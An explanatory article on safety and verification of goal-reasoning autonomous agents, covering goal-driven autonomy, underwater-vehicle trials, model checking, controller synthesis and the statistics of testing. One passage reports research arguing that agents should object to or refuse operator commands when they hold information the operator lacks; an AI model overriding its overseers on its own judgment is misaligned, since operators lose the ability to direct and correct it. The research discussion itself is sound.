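# Safety of goal-reasoning agents that learn online in complex, unpredictable environments

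## What a goal-reasoning agent is and what would have to be guaranteed

Goal reasoning is a field of artificial intelligence that studies agents that can reason about their own goals and change them while acting. An agent here is a program or robot that senses its environment and acts in it. A goal-reasoning agent usually starts with a goal from its operator, the person who sends it out and who may not be reachable afterwards. When something unexpected happens, the agent can suspend that goal, drop it, put another goal ahead of it, or form a new goal that nobody assigned.

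*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a survey of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, gives two conditions that make this ability worth having. The first is that the operator is not always available. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks. The second is that nobody can supply a table of the right goal for every situation the agent might meet. With such a table, the agent could look up its goal instead of reasoning about it.

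Designers give the agent discretion because they cannot foresee every situation it will face. The safety problem starts here, because they also cannot check in advance every decision it will make in those situations.

### Changing the plan and changing the goal

In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal and a description of the available actions, and it returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The program does not monitor what happens when the agent carries out the sequence, and it cannot change the goal. Replanning adds monitoring, so that when the plan fails, the planner looks for another way to reach the same goal. A goal-reasoning agent can replan, but it can also decide to change the goal itself.

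In 2014 Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, illustrated the difference with a robot that must travel from one point to another through a current. The robot has a preferred corridor, which it should follow if it can, and a larger box, which it must not leave. The real current differs from the forecast, and the robot drifts out of the corridor. It could then:

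- widen its expectations, so that this much drift no longer counts as a problem
- repair the plan, for instance by allowing more time
- plan the route again from scratch, if an obstacle has turned up on the way
- defer the goal until conditions improve
- abandon the goal and formulate a new one.

The first three responses leave the goal unchanged, so an operator who knows the goal still knows what the robot is trying to achieve, even if its actions are unexpected. Once the robot can defer or replace the goal, its program chooses which goal to pursue and when, and the operator can predict its behavior much less reliably from the original instruction.

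### The environment model and the goal function

The agent needs some description of how the world works, and Aha writes this environment model as a tuple:

M = (S, A, E, γ)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions the agent can take, and E the set of outside events, such as a shift in the current or the arrival of another vessel. The last element, γ, is the state transition function:

γ: S × (A ∪ E) → 2^S

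The transition function takes a state together with an action or an event and returns a set of possible next states, because the agent often cannot tell exactly which state will result. (2^S is the collection of all subsets of S.) Strictly, the states are belief states, which describe what the agent takes to be the case, and Aha does not assume that the model M is complete or correct. In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) use separate notation for the environment and the model of it, and point out that in complex environments the agent has only partial access to the states, the events and the transition function. A guarantee derived from M therefore holds in the real environment only to the extent that M fits that environment.

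The planner takes the model, the current state s and the current goal g. It returns a list of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, called the plan, and a list of expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, where χᵢ describes what should hold after action aᵢ.

None of this yet allows the goal to change. For that, Aha turns to a formal model by the AI researcher Michael Cox, who defines a function β that maps a state and a goal to a possibly new goal:

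β(s, g) → g′

Cox builds β from a set Δ of transformations δ, each of which turns one goal into another. Examples are deleting a goal, adding a subgoal, and the null transformation, which changes nothing. The agent selects a sequence of these and applies them in order, so that g′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g))). An agent that only replans is the special case in which β(s, g) = g for every state s. Because Δ includes the null transformation, keeping the current goal is also a choice the agent makes through β, and it can be the wrong one.

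### The four steps of goal-driven autonomy

Cox's function does not specify how an agent arrives at the new goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the best-known answer, goal-driven autonomy, along with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). While a plan is running, the agent repeats four steps.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
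|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | The expectation for the latest action, and the state the agent observes after it | A discrepancy, if the two do not match |
| Explanation generation | The discrepancy, and the states before and after the action | A hypothesis about the cause |
| Goal formulation | The discrepancy, the explanation and the current state | A new goal |
| Goal management | The new goal and the set of pending goals | An updated set, and the one goal that goes to the planner next |

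The planner then produces a new plan with new expectations, and the cycle begins again.

Goal-driven autonomy does not prescribe an algorithm for any of its steps. Two agents can both follow the scheme and share almost no code, so any assurance has to be specific to an implementation. Each step also depends on the ones before it. If the detector misses a discrepancy, the later steps never run, and if the explanation is false, a sound rule for choosing goals can still produce a bad goal. Detection also depends heavily on the agent's expectations, since an agent that expects a range of values will notice fewer discrepancies than one that expects an exact figure.

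The scheme is also limited in how it compares possible goals. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) classes goal-driven autonomy as one way of changing a planner's goal, and notes that the studies it lists do not explicitly evaluate alternative goals against each other.

Roberts and colleagues proposed a richer alternative, the goal lifecycle, which attaches constraints to each goal and moves the goal through a series of modes. The agent formulates the goal, selects it, expands it into possible plans, commits to one plan and dispatches that plan for execution. If something notable happens, the agent can send the goal back to an earlier mode. The lifecycle thus represents suspending and revising a goal, which goal-driven autonomy does not model explicitly.

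### An underwater vehicle that retreats from sonar

The Naval Research Laboratory put a goal-driven autonomy agent aboard an Iver2, a 19-kilogram commercial underwater vehicle with a top speed of about 2 metres per second. Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues (2018), in *Special Issue on Goal Reasoning*, knew of no earlier use of this approach on an underwater vehicle. The agent ran on its own single-core processor and sent its decisions to a separate motion controller, which set the heading, speed and depth and avoided collisions.

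The task came from mine countermeasures. The operator gave the vehicle three goals: reach a start location, survey a set region from there, and return to the launch point. During the survey, an unexpected surface vessel crossed the area. It made only engine noise in the neutral version of the scenario, but in the hostile version it also emitted active sonar pings, a sign that it was searching for the underwater vehicle.

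In the neutral version, the plan contains no expectation of engine noise, so the detector reports a discrepancy when the noise appears. The explanation generator attributes the noise to a vessel within range. No goal rule applies to a vessel that is merely nearby, so the agent formulates no new goal and continues the survey.

The agent also detects the pings as a discrepancy, but this time it infers that a hostile vessel is within range. That explanation triggers a goal rule, which generates a high-priority goal of reaching a "safe point". The goal manager ranks the goals by priority and puts the retreat first, and the planner works out a route. When the pinging stops, the explanation generator infers that the hostile vessel has gone, and the agent resumes its earlier goal and completes the mission.

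Aha reports 25 trials in simulation and six in the water at the laboratory's Chesapeake Bay site. The simulated trials varied the mode (hostile or neutral) and other conditions, such as the vessel's route. Three of the water trials were hostile and three were neutral. The agent responded correctly in all 31 trials.

The six bay trials used a real underwater vehicle in real water, but the surface vessel was simulated throughout. The agent received sonar input already labelled "engine noise" or "active pings", so the trials did not test whether it could tell the two apart. The designers wrote the goal rules by hand and had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to a ping. The bay was calm, the missions were short, and the vehicle went no deeper than 0.75 metres. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who ran the trials, call the work preliminary and the scenario notional.

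There were also few trials. If we treat them as independent and run under the same conditions, six successes out of six are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 39 per cent, and 25 out of 25 with a rate as high as 11 per cent. The trials show that the loop can run on a real vehicle's limited hardware and carry out a response that its designers had already chosen. They were not meant to test whether the agent would find a good goal in a situation nobody had thought of.

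Wilson and Aha, two of the same researchers, later described the agent's goal selection as reactive and myopic in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021). The agent did not accurately estimate the resources a goal would use, or check whether a detour now would leave enough power to finish the survey later. Their new model plans whole sequences of goals and counts risk against them. In preliminary tests against two baselines, none of its four methods for choosing a sequence improved both reward and risk, although one incurred less risk than both baselines.

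### The two guarantees

In a survey, Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and asks how to ensure that an agent's changes of goal, plan or action stay consistent with what the operator intended. Aha says the agent must be guaranteed to operate correctly both when an operator oversees it directly and when it acts on its own.

An operator's ability to step in doesn't guarantee safety, because people miss things. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites experiments in which people controlling several uncrewed aircraft frequently failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted. Correct operation can also require the agent to disobey, because the operator may lack information that the agent has. Aha sees a need for agents that can object to a command or even refuse it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues build agents of this kind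 around directives, built-in conditions that the agent must respect whatever task it has been given.

When the operator is out of reach, nobody can correct a poor choice, so the agent itself must hold the operator's intent in a form it can use. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which are constraints that must always hold, from transient goals, which direct the agent towards a particular target. An autonomous car's destination is a transient goal, and its safety constraints are invariant goals. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress. An underwater vehicle that fled from every engine noise would stay safe but never finish a survey, so "operating correctly" has to cover both the limits and the task.

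Verification is one of two broad ways to support such a guarantee. It means showing, by proof or by exhaustive search of a model, that a stated property holds. In Cox's notation, a suitable property might be that for every state s the agent can reach, and every goal g it might then hold, β(s, g) is a goal the operator would accept. Checking this is feasible for a handful of hand-written rules and two sound labels. The check would show that the agent retreats whenever it believes a hostile vessel is near, but not that the belief is right.

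Assurance is the wider task of justifying confidence that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It draws on verification as well as trials, evidence about the sensors, and a description of the conditions in which the system will operate. An assurance case presents all of this as a structured argument.

### What complicates them

Aha names two complications. The first is that no one can predict every situation in a complex environment. The property above covers "every state s the agent can reach", but designers can check only the states in their model. The Iver2's model had engine noise and pings. A fishing net, a failing sensor or two vessels at once would have fallen outside it, and Aha lists hardware faults and multiple surface vessels among the harder scenarios still to be tried.

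The second complication is online learning, in which an agent changes a model or decision rule based on experience gathered after deployment. In an early example, Powell and colleagues replaced ARTUE's hand-written goal rules with learned ones. The new version, T-ARTUE, learned its rules in a Navy training simulator by asking an expert questions and receiving criticism after each run, with an automated stand-in playing the expert. When the agent saw signs of a storm, for instance, it would ask what to do and receive the goal of sheltering its ship. After several similar cases, it would propose a general rule for the expert to confirm.

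The agent learned quickly, reaching 90 per cent of the best attainable performance after five trials in one scenario and fifteen in the other. But it could pick the right goal for a bad reason, such as seeking shelter partly because of where a helicopter happened to be, and the expert then had to point out which facts mattered. When the researchers removed the expert's criticism, the agent sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made a wrong assumption early on that it could not correct through its own questions. An agent working alone would also lack this criticism. Wilson and Aha's underwater vehicles avoid the problem by not extending their goal-selection knowledge while submerged and out of contact.

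T-ARTUE learned how to choose goals. Aha is concerned with agents that also learn the models they use to make that choice, which describe other agents as well as the physical environment. A peer agent is any other agent, friendly, neutral or hostile, whose actions affect the same environment. A peer model describes what a peer agent wants and how it will act. Unlike currents and weather, peer agents have their own goals and can respond to what the agent does, so the agent has to anticipate their actions, as a chess player anticipates an opponent's moves.

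Aha's survey describes a program that controls uncrewed aircraft in simulated air combat and uses models of hostile aircraft to recognise what they are doing. It won 165 and lost 5 four-against-four engagements with an agent that former fighter pilots had helped to design. Aha proposes extending the program to learn models of enemy aircraft and missiles as it operates. The win rate is good evidence of competence in those scenarios, but it does not measure whether the program would stay within a commander's limits, or what would happen to those limits as its models changed.

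In a hypothetical extension of the Chesapeake Bay trial, the vehicle stays at sea for weeks without contact. It keeps its hand-written goal rules but revises an environment model of currents and background noise, and a peer model of how surface vessels behave. After many days near a busy channel, it comes to expect engine noise there, so the noise no longer produces a discrepancy and the agent stops looking for an explanation. Several vessels ping and pass without approaching, and the vehicle begins updating its peer model to treat pinging as harmless. When a vessel that is hunting for the vehicle arrives, the explanation generator does not classify it as hostile, and the rule that calls for a retreat never applies. The goal rules have not changed since launch, but the vehicle pursues a different goal because the beliefs that feed those rules have changed. Any proof or trial completed before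 launch applied to the models the vehicle started with.

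## How an agent that changes goals is verified when its models stay fixed

A goal-reasoning agent is easiest to verify when its rules and models stay fixed after launch, because the program the designers checked is still the one running weeks later. The usual tool is model checking, which searches every state a finite model can reach and reports any run that breaks a stated property.

### A property, a counterexample and a count

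Consider an invented and much simplified version of the underwater vehicle. Its model records whether the agent believes there is engine noise, whether it believes a hostile vessel is near, which goal it is pursuing, which goals are pending, and what stage its current plan has reached. The designers want to show that whenever the agent believes a hostile vessel is near, it adopts the goal of retreating. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the property is:

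□(B hostile_near ⇒ ◇G retreat)

The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". B marks something the agent believes, and G marks a goal it holds.

Suppose the programmer wrote the retreat rule so that it applies only during the survey. The checker finds a run in which the vehicle completes the survey, returns to the launch point and waits there for recovery. Pings then lead the agent to believe that a hostile vessel is near, but no rule applies. The run can continue forever without the agent adopting the goal of retreating. This counterexample shows the programmer which condition to remove. Sea trials would expose the mistake only if someone thought to send a hostile vessel after the survey had finished.

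The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard algorithm for this search. The checker turns the negation of the property into an automaton, combines it with the model, and looks for a loop that the automaton accepts. Any such loop is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds in every run of the model.

The checker tests only the properties the designers wrote. The property above sets no deadline, so an agent that retreats an hour after the first ping satisfies it. Designers who want an immediate retreat have to specify it, for instance by requiring the agent to adopt the new goal within one reasoning cycle.

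The search also grows quickly with the number of goals. The simplified vehicle has four goals: reach the start, survey, return and retreat. It pursues one of them, and each of the other three is either pending or not, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 combinations. If each plan has five stages and the agent has two yes-or-no beliefs, there are 640 states. The table gives the counts for ten goals, first when only the set of pending goals matters and then when their order matters too.

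| | 4 goals | 10 goals | 10 goals, pending goals in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and pending goals | 32 | 5,120 | 9,864,100 |
| With 5 plan stages | 160 | 25,600 | 49,320,500 |
| With 2 yes-or-no beliefs | 640 | 102,400 | 197,282,000 |

Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of states in the bottom row. The agent may never reach many of these states, but the checker has to determine which ones it can reach. Representing the ocean realistically would make the model far larger, so researchers usually verify only part of the system.

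### Checking choices against every possible input

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verify only the agent's decisions and leave the physical world out of the model. They write their agents in a belief-desire-intention language. Each agent stores beliefs (which may be incomplete or wrong), long-term goals (desires), and the goals it is actively pursuing (intentions). Its plans specify what to do given particular beliefs and goals.

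A conventional safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues check □B¬bad instead, which concerns only what the agent believes about bad events. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, apply the same idea to the choice of goals:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

Verification aims to show that the agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous option. That is, if the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ.

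To check such properties, the researchers first read the agent's program and list the perceptions that could reach it. They then connect the agent to a test environment that supplies these perceptions at random. At each random choice, the checker, Agent Java PathFinder, splits the run and follows every branch, so it covers every combination of the listed perceptions, however unlikely. It runs the agent's actual code, which removes the risk that a hand-built model differs from the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this tool for robots, and notes that the checking is done offline, so it doesn't slow the agent in operation.

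In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a trapped person. The checker proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

Neither result says that the robot will find anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

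- the robot believes it sees the person if, and only if, they are in the same square
- the robot believes it is in a given square if, and only if, it is there
- the person stays in one square.

Given these assumptions, a short logical proof shows that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof needs the third assumption because the person might otherwise keep moving into squares the robot has already left.

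The approach has also found faults in working software. Dennis and colleagues checked a program that moves satellites into formation and switches fuel lines when a thruster breaks. Its developers had not designed it for verification, and they had already tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig. Model checking led them to add plans for cases they had missed, such as a thruster that reports a fault again after a successful repair. Fisher and colleagues describe a fault caused by the interaction of goals that were each reasonable on their own. If the satellite was ordered to a new position while recovering from a fuel leak, it could try to move to two places at once. Such faults are a particular concern in goal reasoning and are hard to find by testing one goal at a time.

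The search grew steeply with the number of possible failures. With one target position and no failures, it covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop. When any of the three thrusters could fail, it covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes. This longer run proved only that, if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. It was feasible to check the stronger property, that the satellite comes to believe it is in position despite a repairable fault, only when a single thruster could fail.

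The checks restrict the environment somewhat, although Fisher and colleagues call it "unrestricted". Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so perceptions change only when the agent acts. They often limit the values that a perception can take. They also read the other agents' code to work out which messages an agent might receive, which leaves out agents from outside the system, corrupted messages and deliberate deception. Checks on an underwater vehicle operating among hostile vessels would need to cover these cases.

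In other respects, the inputs cover more than would normally happen. When the researchers checked an adaptive cruise control, they included cases of the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. These cases add states to the search, but a faulty sensor could produce that input.

The cruise control also shows how a check on an agent's decisions can build on a proof about physics. Other researchers had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they obey certain rules, including one about when a car may accelerate. Dennis and colleagues gave their agent further goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and proved that it still accelerates only when it believes the distance to the car ahead is safe. The combined argument holds only if the system calculates that distance correctly.

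In *vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet present a language that suits goal reasoning more directly, because its rules can explicitly adopt and drop goals. They translate its programs for a probabilistic model checker, and have tried the approach on a logistics system with three real mobile robots. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state, so it can account for sensors that are usually right but sometimes wrong. Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove, for example, that if sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. Such a proof would concern the agent's beliefs rather than the actual state of the world, and it would depend on someone having measured the two 98 per cent figures.

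### Using the model checker to choose goals and plans

*GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) puts the model checker inside the agent. The framework, designed for underwater vehicles that work alone for long periods, uses the same search to produce and verify plans.

They represent a mission as a goal task network, a hierarchy in which each task or goal e has three parts:

e = ⟨E, g, τ⟩

E is the set of subtasks and subgoals, g is a condition called the guard, and τ describes how the state changes. A task can begin when its guard is true, and the vehicle has achieved a goal when that goal's guard is true.

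The researchers translate this network into the input language of a model checker called Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT). PAT then checks whether the model can reach a state in which the mission is complete. If it can, PAT returns a sequence of actions that leads there, and the vehicle uses that sequence as its plan.

The model has a single score that combines the rewards for achieving goals with a penalty for the energy used, and PAT chooses between goals by looking for the plan with the highest score. In the example mission, returning to the recovery point has a far larger reward than all the survey points combined. A vehicle short of energy therefore tends to skip survey points before it gives up on returning to the recovery point.

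PAT can also detect goals that conflict. In one example, the vehicle has finished its survey and must report the results. No friendly ship is close enough for acoustic communication, so the vehicle would have to surface and use a satellite link, but a hostile vessel is nearby. PAT finds no plan that both delivers the report and avoids contact with the hostile vessel. The designers then add a task that moves the vehicle away first, and PAT finds a plan.

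Because the planning model is already in the checker's language, Bride and colleagues can verify the model itself. They proved that it never generates a plan in which the vehicle

- runs into an obstacle
- runs out of battery during the mission
- surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel.

These results cover every plan the model can produce, whichever goals the agent selects, but they hold only within the model. In the published code, a move takes the vehicle from one listed position to the next in a single step. A separate program then draws the smooth path that the vehicle follows, and Bride and colleagues did not verify that program. A proof that the listed positions avoid every obstacle therefore does not show that the path between them avoids every obstacle.

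The researchers measured planning time on the type of chip fitted to their modified REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle. In the simpler version, PAT chose only which areas to survey and in what order. In the detailed version, it also chose where to enter and leave each area.

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s |
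| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s |
| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s |

Going from four areas to five made the detailed version about seven times slower, and Bride and colleagues judged it feasible only for fewer than three areas. For harder problems, they propose letting a faster but unverified planner suggest a plan, then checking whether the verified model can reproduce it. If it can, the plan has the same proven properties as PAT's own plans. Otherwise, the system rejects the plan and asks for another. Checking one plan is much faster than searching through all possible plans, but the accepted plan may not be the best.

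Bride and colleagues also report a simulated mission with three survey areas and a randomly occurring current that doubled the vehicle's energy use. The first survey should have used 14,400 units of energy but used 23,284. The system raised its forecast of future consumption to 162 per cent of the original estimate and dropped one area because it could no longer survey all three. It finished the mission, and each replanning took about a second.

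A single simulated run shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail. The battery proof applies only to plans whose energy use matches the model, and on the run's first survey the vehicle used 62 per cent more energy than the model predicted. The mission continued because of spare energy and a new plan, which the proof does not cover.

### Building a controller from its specification

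Designers can have a program construct a controller that satisfies the specification, instead of checking a finished one. This is called synthesis. The Situated Decision Process, the disaster-response system in Aha's survey, uses synthesis for a team of air and ground vehicles that look for survivors, damaged infrastructure and usable routes.

A central mission manager does the goal reasoning. It follows the goal lifecycle of Roberts and colleagues and schedules the plan it commits to. Other components pass the resulting commands to individual vehicles. Each vehicle then follows a finite automaton (a set of modes with rules for switching between them) that the system synthesises from a temporal-logic specification. A vehicle might switch modes when it detects something notable, or return to base when its fuel runs low.

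The synthesis program treats the problem as a game between the vehicle and its environment. It looks for a strategy that meets the vehicle's requirements whatever the environment does, as long as the environment keeps to the stated assumptions. The specification therefore has this form:

environment assumptions ⇒ vehicle requirements

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if the environment breaks an assumption, the specification no longer requires anything of the vehicle. For example, if the designers assumed that the base always has room to land and the base fills up, a controller can satisfy its specification and still have no safe response.

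*Leveraging Heterogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems for Environmental Conflict Resolution*, by Cao, Warnke and colleagues, addresses a similar problem. Its synthesised controllers guarantee safety and task completion under specific assumptions, but a robot may be unable to finish its task if it meets an obstacle that was not in the model. The framework lets robots with different abilities help each other when this happens.

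In the disaster-response system, the guarantee covers how a vehicle carries out its command, but not whether the mission manager chose the right goal. A vehicle can follow its specification perfectly even if the manager has sent it to survey an empty airport while survivors wait elsewhere.

The computation needed for synthesis also limits the size of the team. Aha reports that it grows with the square of the number of goals and calls synthesis intractable for large teams. GRIM (Goal Reasoning with Information Measures), an implementation of the system, reduces this computation by first assigning missions to vehicles, so that each controller needs a smaller specification.

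Aha's group tested GRIM in a simulation where two vehicles surveyed an airport and two office buildings. Under changing conditions, GRIM completed more goals when it could repair, postpone or otherwise revise a goal that was running into problems. This is evidence that goal reasoning was useful, but it does not test the controllers' guarantees in a real disaster area.

### When a correct choice causes harm

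All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment. A proof can show that the property holds if the assumptions are true, but other evidence has to show that they are true. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in writing the assumptions out, because a user can then see what the result depends on without searching through a simulation's code.

Fisher and colleagues therefore separate whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate. Their method verifies only the first. In the rescue example, the sensors might miss a survivor under the rubble, and the robot would then leave that person behind. They say this does not make the system incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

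They defend this standard by comparing the agent with a human pilot. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with adequate information will try to keep it safe. Engineers can examine an autonomous agent's decision-making directly and prove that the agent tries to stay safe. This is an advantage, especially when investigators need to know whether an accident came from a bad decision or bad information.

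But properties about beliefs can be too easy to satisfy. An underwater vehicle that never believes a hostile vessel is near satisfies the rule about retreating, because the condition that should trigger a retreat never arises. A vehicle with a broken sonar could pass the check for this reason. Designers can add a second property that links perceptions to beliefs:

□(P ping ⇒ ◇B hostile_near)

P marks a perception available to the agent, so the property requires that every reported ping eventually lead the agent to believe a hostile vessel is near. An agent that ignores pings would now fail, but one whose sonar labels a ping as engine noise would still pass. The Iver2 trials could not have revealed that fault because they used ready-made labels.

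To find such faults, designers have to take measurements, such as how often the sonar mislabels a ping at different ranges and in different waters. If the agent's models stay fixed, designers can collect this evidence before launch and combine it with the proof. The evidence remains useful as long as the sensors and the waters stay similar to those the designers measured.

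## Why designers cannot list every situation in advance

Goal reasoning is meant for settings where nobody can supply a table of the right goal for every situation. Aha writes such a table as a function from the set of situations S to the set of goals G:

F: S → G

A table of every situation quickly becomes too long to write. If thirty yes-or-no facts matter to the choice of goal, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A designer who spent one second on each would need 34 years. Many of the facts that matter at sea, such as position and speed, can take more than two values, which makes the table even longer.

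Designers therefore write rules that each cover many situations, such as the Iver2's rule to retreat from a hostile vessel. Such a rule also sets the goal in situations its author never considered, and it can refer only to facts that someone thought to include.

### Three kinds of gap

Some gaps arise because the designers modeled every part of a situation but never considered the parts together. Suppose an underwater vehicle has one rule for sonar pings and another for a low battery, and the pings start when the battery is too low to reach the safe point. Verification can help because a model checker tests combinations that people overlook. This kind of search revealed that the satellite was trying to move to two places at once.

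The model can also lack an entire kind of event. Suppose the vehicle runs into a fishing net, and its model includes currents and fixed obstacles but nothing that can grip the vehicle. The propeller turns but the vehicle doesn't move, so the agent detects a discrepancy. Its explanation generator can choose only among causes in the model, so it may attribute the discrepancy to a strong current. The planner may then increase thrust, which tightens the net. Model checking won't reveal this problem, because no state of the model contains a net. Either the designers have to add nets to the model or the agent has to learn about them.

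The last kind of gap is an undecided goal, where the agent may understand the situation but nobody has settled what it should do. For example, the vehicle might pick up a distress beacon from a sinking boat. It could surface and relay the position to rescuers, but that would end the survey and reveal the vehicle to a hostile vessel nearby. Better models would help the agent predict the result of each choice but not determine which result the operator would prefer, so a person has to decide, either before launch or over a communication link.

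*La VIDA* (Addison, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which events invalidate an agent's goals and leave it little guidance on choosing new ones. Addison gives the agent a motivation system that prompts and limits its choice of goals and changes gradually with experience. In experiments, the agent achieved more useful goals on average with this system than without it. But someone still has to decide beforehand, in more general terms, what counts as useful and what the agent's motivations should be at the start.

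When an agent learns about something its designers did not anticipate, it can face new choices that they did not plan for either. For example, once the vehicle has learned what a net is, someone has to decide whether it may cut a fishing crew's gear to free itself.

### What a run of successful trials shows

Designers who can't list every situation can still test the agent in many of them. If the agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

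p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The first two rows of the table cover the Iver2's trials in the water and in simulation.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 50% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If the agent fails once in a long series of n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

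*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

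Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If they were 20 per cent safer, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. The human death rate might also change in that time, as it did when it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to the 2013 figure.

Road testing is much more informative about common failures. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

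Software that controls aircraft has to meet an even stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

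They also asked whether testers could predict reliability from the rate at which they find and fix bugs. For one program, the trend suggested that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Most goal-reasoning agents don't need to be that reliable, and they change goals far less often than a flight controller processes inputs, which makes faster testing possible. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must also work out whether each answer was right. To test a goal-reasoning agent, they would need to know which goal was right, and where the goal is undecided they have no answer to check against.

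Fast testing also requires a simulator, which produces only the situations its authors built into it. The bound on the failure rate depends on the mix of situations in the trials:

p = Σ D(s) f(s)

D(s) is the share of trials in which situation s occurs, and f(s) is the probability that the agent fails in that situation. The sum runs over all situations. If either D or f changes, the old bound no longer applies.

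Suppose that two vessels appear at once in one mission out of every thousand, and that the agent always fails when they do. Its failure rate is then 0.1 per cent, and it has a 97.5 per cent chance of passing 25 trials in a row. If the operator then sends the same agent to a busy strait, where two vessels appear together on one mission in five, its failure rate rises to 20 per cent.

Online learning also changes f. Butler and Finelli note that a failure probability that varies over time makes testing even harder, because testers must estimate it separately at each point of interest in the mission. For a learning agent, the time since launch isn't enough to identify what they are testing, because two copies launched on the same day may behave differently a month later if they have met different vessels.

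### Tests with changes that the designers do not know about

Testers can also change the environment without warning to see how the agent copes. DARPA (2019), the US military's advanced research agency, announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme to study this problem, and gave an adversary's surprise actions and unfamiliar terrain as examples. The programme ran until 2023. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles for testing AI systems, gives the programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates assumptions in the agent's model of the world, which includes other agents.

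*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams in the programme built agents while six separate teams evaluated them and kept the planned changes secret from the builders. If the same people had done both jobs, the builders would have known what changes to expect.

The evaluators sorted the changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. A change in relations might swap the starting positions of the rooks and bishops. A new kind of event might return captured pieces to the board after a delay. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three test environments and a military one.

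*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for an agent that played Monopoly against three standard opponents. In each trial of 100 games, the evaluators introduced one change partway through and kept it for the remaining games. The table shows some of the results. A trial counts as a detection only if the agent noticed the change without first raising a false alarm.

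| Change to the game | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| New classes of object or action, hard | 48% | 28.9% |
| Changed values such as rents, medium | 90% | 94.4% |
| Changed values such as rents, hard | 75% | 61.5% |
| Rearranged board or property sets, hard | 32% | 81.6% |

Against the hardest new classes, the agent won little more than 25 per cent of its games, the share that each of four equally good players would win. Yet it won more games than usual on the rearranged boards, even though it correctly detected the change in only a third of trials. Some changes may have made the game easier for it, but the evaluators didn't disclose the details.

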